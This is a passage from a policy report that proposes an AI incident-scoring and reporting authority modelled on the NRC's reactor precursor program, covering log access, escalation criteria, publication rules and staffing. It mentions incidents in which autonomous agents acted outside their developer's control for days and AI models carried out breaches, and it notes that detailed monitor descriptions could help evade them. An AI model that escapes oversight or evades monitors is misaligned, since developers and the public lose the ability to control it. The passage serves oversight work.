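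| EU AI Office | On request | Yes, backed by fines | High |
| National AI institutes | By agreement with the developer | Generally none | High, but they need developers' cooperation |
| Outside evaluators, such as METR | By invitation | None | Partial, since the developer sets the terms |
| Auditor under the White House accord | Depends on the terms of the audit | None under the accord | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditor |
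| Frontier Model Forum | Whatever members choose to share | None | Low |

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, demand information from developers and evaluate their models itself. But the accord that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 is voluntary, according to the Associated Press, so a company could presumably withdraw from an audit it disliked.

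The AI Office is the only body in the table that is independent and has a clear power to get logs. But outside evaluators, such as those who investigated the Hugging Face attack, have more experience reading them.

An authority could combine the two by using its legal powers to obtain the logs and hiring evaluators to read them. The NRC does something like this when it pays Idaho National Laboratory to screen LERs. The authority should choose the evaluators itself, even if developers pay for them through a fee, because an evaluator who depends on a developer to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism.

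### What a score sets off

A precursor score carries no penalty by itself, but NRC risk estimates do affect what happens after an event. The NRC uses a quick estimate to help set the size of the inspection team, and inspection findings above Green can lead to further inspections. The NRC also sends each final precursor analysis to the plant's owner, who is supposed to use it in the plant's program for learning from experience.

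NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains that a 1974 law requires the agency to report the worst events, called abnormal occurrences, to Congress, now once a year. One of the seven events in that edition, at a medical imaging company in Massachusetts, had happened the year before. The NRC's staff had not been notified immediately, and the contractor that maintains the database did not flag the event until January 2026. Even a mature system can miss an event if nobody has to read the reports that go into its database.

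The state AI laws specify who receives a report but have no comparable rules for what must follow a serious one. An authority could set the required responses in advance, using the ranks from 0 to 3 described earlier. At rank 1, the developer would write a full account. At rank 2, investigators would get the logs and other developers would receive a warning. At rank 3, the affected work would stop until the failed barriers passed their tests again. Under these rules, the Hugging Face attack would have led to an outside investigation at either of its possible ratings. The discovery on 5 July would have led to one only if the analyst had raised its rating because of the earlier warnings.

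### When to tell other countries

Some AI incidents also need a response from more than one government. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for sorting incidents into three groups: those to escalate because they need international coordination, those to alert other countries about, and those to discard.

An analyst first checks that AI helped cause the incident and that it is in scope. The analyst then immediately escalates three kinds of incident, whether or not anyone has confirmed harm: AI help with weapons of mass destruction, the theft or escape of model weights, and a developer's loss of control. This step is based on the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report any case of smallpox. The analyst groups other incidents by cause, then considers how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders and whether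 it is reversible. A near miss can lead to an alert if it reveals a weakness that other developers may share.

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five were escalated, two led to alerts and three were discarded. The case they classed as loss of control, in which an autonomous agent pursued the wrong strategy, led only to an alert.

The Hugging Face attack would be hard to classify. The agents acted outside OpenAI's control for days, which suggests escalating immediately, but the company could still shut them down once it noticed. One analyst might escalate the attack and another might issue an alert. "Loss of developer control" needs a definition precise enough to apply within hours, such as one that sets a time limit for stopping every copy.

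Such criteria also depend on what each organization can see. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, argue that for the most serious incidents no single organization sees the whole path from cause to harm. In July, Hugging Face could see an attack but not who was behind it, while OpenAI had the agents' logs but had not connected them to the attack. An authority receiving reports from both might have made the connection several days sooner.

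### Publication and secrecy

The NRC publishes its detailed precursor analyses, including those of complicated events that fall just short of the threshold. But its contractor doesn't screen security-related LERs, and the precursor program doesn't score them. This omission probably matters little for reactors, because most known paths to core damage start with equipment faults or human error.

The same exclusion would remove most of the useful cases for AI. The Hugging Face attack and the breaches by Anthropic's models were both security and safety incidents. Wei and Heim note that sharing details of a security flaw can help attackers, while sharing details of a safety hazard is essential for learning. An AI authority would have to share the safety details in a report while withholding the security details that could help attackers.

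Releasing the information in stages would resolve much of the conflict. The authority would get the full report immediately, and whoever can fix the flaw would get the technical details. Other developers would get a warning that describes which barriers failed and how to check their own. The public version could follow after the repair, or after a fixed limit such as 90 days, so that a slow repair doesn't delay publication indefinitely. OpenAI published its detailed account of the Hugging Face attack well within that limit, so this deadline seems realistic.

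Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding an analysis. The dates, the barriers that failed and how long they took to restore reveal little about how a company trains its models. But people could use exact descriptions of monitors to evade them, and future models might learn from those descriptions in training. The authority could keep those descriptions confidential and still publish the score and the reasons for it.

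California has chosen more secrecy than this. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law and provides for annual summaries of anonymized, aggregated information, starting in 2027. Other developers would learn little from an entry that reads "one monitoring failure", just as reactor operators learned little from the heading "valve malfunctions" in 1977.

Secrecy can also begin inside the company. Wei and Heim warn that firms may keep fewer records if they expect those records to be used in a lawsuit. A reporting law should therefore specify which logs a developer must keep and for how long.

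### Staff and skills

The precursor program's caseload gives a rough idea of how many people an AI scoring office would need. The first two counts in the table are from 2024. The ten detailed analyses a year and the equal caseload for AI are assumptions. The hours are guesses, and they are higher for AI because analysts would have no ready-made model of each system.

| Task | Events a year | Hours each, nuclear | Hours each, AI |
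|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | 165 | 2 | 4 |
| Analyst's review | 24 | 40 | 120 |
| Detailed analysis | 10 | 200 | 600 |
| Total, plus a quarter for checking | | 4,100 | 11,900 |

At 1,600 working hours a year, that is two to three people for reactors and seven or eight for AI. If the guesses are wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the AI office would need between four and 15 people. These estimates leave out the people who build and maintain the risk models, on whom the nuclear analysts depend heavily.

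Inspection takes far more work than scoring. Before the recent cuts, the NRC's baseline program took about 2,000 hours a year at each of roughly 55 sites. That is about 110,000 hours a year, some 27 times the estimate for scoring. AI has fewer sites, and two resident inspectors at each of eight developers would be 16 people. A national government could afford that, but a small state office probably could not.

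Finding the right people may be harder than paying for them. The office would need security engineers who can follow an agent through thousands of commands, statisticians who can test whether barriers fail together, and people who study how tired or hurried staff respond to alerts. The precursor program's manager, Christopher Hunter, joined it in 2002 and has performed dozens of precursor analyses, according to NRC's *Christopher Hunter* profile. An AI office would at first have nobody with that much experience. It could start by having two analysts score the 2026 incidents separately, to see how much their scores differ before a company's work depends on one of them.
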